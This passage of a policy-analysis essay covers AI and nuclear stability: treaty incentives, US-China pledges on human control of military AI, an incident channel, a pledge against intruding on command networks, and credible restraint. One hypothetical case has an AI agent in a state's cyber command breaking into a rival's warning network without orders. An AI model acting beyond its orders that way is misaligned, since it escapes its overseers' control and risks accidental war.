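Pimpale himself objects that the leading state has no reason to join a treaty that would benefit only the trailing state. He argues that traditional arms control worked only where it burdened both sides equally. The 1972 agreements fit this claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited both missile defences and offensive missiles, and each gave up something the other feared.

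The objection is weaker if B would respond to A's build-up in a way that hurts A. Suppose A expects interceptors to be worth 40 and to cost 20. It gains 20 if B does nothing. But if B switches to launch on warning, adding a 5 per cent chance of an accidental war that would do A 500 worth of harm, the expected harm is 25, which leaves A 5 worse off than if it had built nothing. A would then do better to accept a cap. However, B has to convince A that it would respond this way, and A may suspect that B would adopt launch on warning even with a treaty.

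Diplomacy in 2026 offers little encouragement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February with no agreed successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls such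 negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage.

The trailing state can also refuse a treaty. China might be more interested in one that limited American interceptors, and the United States might accept that in exchange for a limit on Chinese warheads. But Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes only a general remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons.

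### What the United States and China have agreed about AI

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made this statement (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

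After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two sides' accounts of the summit and found that the governments meant different things by "stability".

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Five days later, after Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would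 next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

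Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

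The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The report does not attribute any rule about military operations to Xi. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Gulf News lists AI among the subjects on which the three leaders in Shenzhen promised to cooperate more closely, but the full text of their declaration in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) does not mention AI.

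The 2024 statement is in writing but covers only one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would cover every major military operation, but the public knows of it from one American official, who did not say what counts as major or how much a human would have to do. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the 2026 understanding in writing.

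Neither rule would stop A from building its secret method. If an officer orders the delay of B's warning reports, a human is still fully in control. The rules address a different danger, that a machine starts or escalates a war nobody chose. Even for that danger, B cannot see who makes the decisions in A's command centre. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides need to define clearly which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on machine recommendations.

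### What an incident channel could tell B

The alert channel might help more with hidden capabilities, depending on what the caller reveals. Suppose an AI agent in state A's cyber command breaks into state B's warning network without orders. If A says nothing and B finds the intrusion, B may think an attack is coming, so A has a reason to call. But a state that had broken in deliberately would also call and claim it was an accident, so B can learn very little from the call alone.

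B would learn more if A also handed over the details of the flaw and removed its code. A state that wanted to keep its access would be reluctant to do this. B still could not be sure, since A might give up one flaw to protect ten others, but B could at least fix that one. The September fact sheet does not say whether callers would have to provide these details.

### A pledge not to attack nuclear command and control

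A and B could also promise not to enter each other's nuclear command and control networks. A would break this promise as soon as it logged in to one of B's networks, so B could look for breaches in its own records without inspecting anything in A's territory. A promise only not to attack the networks would be harder to check, because A could keep an exploit on its own computers for ten years without breaking its word, and B would see the breach only when the war began.

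Suppose B has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding an intruder, and can prove A was responsible in half of those cases. Suppose also that A does not try again after B finds the intruder.

| Years A stays in the network | B finds the intruder | B finds it and can prove it was A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |

If A would lose three times as much from exposure as it would gain from the access, a 25 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. The pledge could therefore discourage A from staying in the network for four years or more, as Volt Typhoon did in some American networks. The pledge would do much less to stop A from breaking in on the first day of a crisis with an exploit it had prepared at home.

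The pledge could have some effect even where B cannot see what A is doing. A government that takes its promises seriously would have to stop funding such operations or hide them from its own lawyers, and an employee who objected could point to a specific rule. If A also keeps its spies out of the warning network, B is less likely to mistake spying for preparation for an attack.

The pledge also has drawbacks. B has to tell A which networks it covers, and the list would help an attacker choose targets. Some networks may carry both nuclear and conventional orders, and A would be reluctant to spare those in a conventional war. The pledge could also make a false alarm more dangerous, because B would see a planted clue or a misread log as a sign that A had broken its promise. And if B trusted the pledge enough to neglect its own defences, it would be worse off than with no pledge.

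### Can a powerful state promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage. It defines "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. A strategy of restraint means deciding not to trample, even with AI that would make it easy, and convincing others of that decision. Restraint is meant to protect the United States, because a rival that expects to be trampled might start a preventive war.

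The promise would have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

Private assurances are "cheap talk" because a state that means to attack can give them as easily as one that doesn't. Patell and Guest therefore turn to costly signals, which use a cost to reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives.

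| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public vow | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a gesture | An aggressive state will pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of upkeep | The same |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit may be too small |

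A gesture with sunk costs can even appeal more to an aggressive state than to a restrained one. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to A, whatever its intentions, and an aggressive A expects to gain another 100 by dominating B later. If a gesture would avert the war at a sunk cost of 30, a restrained A won't make it, but an aggressive A will.

A deposit works better because A loses it only by attacking. If A places 150 with a third party and would forfeit it by attacking B, A would lose more than it gained from an attack worth 100. But the promise has to hold in a future where A is far stronger and perhaps far richer, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. If AI growth makes the attack worth 300 while the deposit is still worth 150, A will attack and forfeit the deposit.

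The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Leaders leave office, and those who remain may want different things once they can achieve dominance. If each new leader has an 80 per cent chance of being someone who would keep the promise, the chance that three in a row would keep it is only 51 per cent. B may therefore have good reason to worry even if it completely believes the present leader.

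A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making trampling impossible or extremely difficult. A could try to build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them even when an operator asks. If B were sure of the guarantee, it would not need to trust A's leaders.

Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can provide this yet. Developers cannot make AI systems reliably refuse requests, and someone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. B would have to confirm that every model it knew about was safe and that A had no others. A harmless-looking model could help design a weapon that works without AI, or help build a successor without those restrictions. Hardware guarantees might enforce some limits but would not solve these problems.

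### Reassurance about secret programmes

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs, which is where the United States would keep a clandestine capability. For some of these programs, the defence secretary can waive normal reporting and inform only a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest's more practical proposals include ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI and declaring that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression.

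They also propose giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Such a law's definition of conflict would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled cyberattack on warning computers might take an hour and involve no soldiers in combat, so it could fall outside that definition.

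More oversight would put more people in a position to object, but it would not show B what the secret programmes contain. Patell and Guest also acknowledge the risk that if the United States suddenly wrote new rules for weapons derived from AI, rivals would conclude that it was about to have such weapons.

Their more speculative ideas include "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and automatically destroying or locking American assets after a first strike. Another is to keep many of America's AI chips abroad, where America could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. But on 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, Global Times reports. The host would also have to notice the first strike in time, and it might not detect a hidden cyberattack.

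### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming new capabilities. Even then, they think a combination of many policies and technical breakthroughs might work. Making restraint credible is easier if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. In that case, a measure that changes a rival's beliefs only slightly may be enough.

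Suppose B would attack A's AI projects if it saw more than a 7 per cent chance that A would gain a decisive advantage and use it against B. That is roughly the threshold for a missile strike when B expects to lose 1,000 by waiting. B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 40 per cent chance that A will get one. A modest set of restraint measures lowers B's estimate of the chance that A would use such an advantage from 40 to 30 per cent. The overall chance then falls from 8 to 6 per cent, which is below B's threshold for attacking.

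| B's view of A's advantage | Chance of trampling before the measures | After the measures | Does B still attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 8% | 6% | No |
| Certain | 40% | 30% | Yes |

The same measures prevent the attack in one case but fall far short in the other. But B's doubts could disappear quickly if it found A's hostile code in its own warning network. B might then double its estimate of A's willingness to use an advantage, from 30 to 60 per cent. Even in the doubtful case, this would raise the chance of trampling to 12 per cent, well above the threshold. A state that wants to reassure its rivals therefore takes a considerable risk by keeping secret access to their nuclear command networks.

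The argument is theoretical, and nobody has tried most of these measures with advanced AI. It also deals only with threats to a country's survival, so A could keep its promise not to trample B and still use a hidden exploit to win the dispute over the island.
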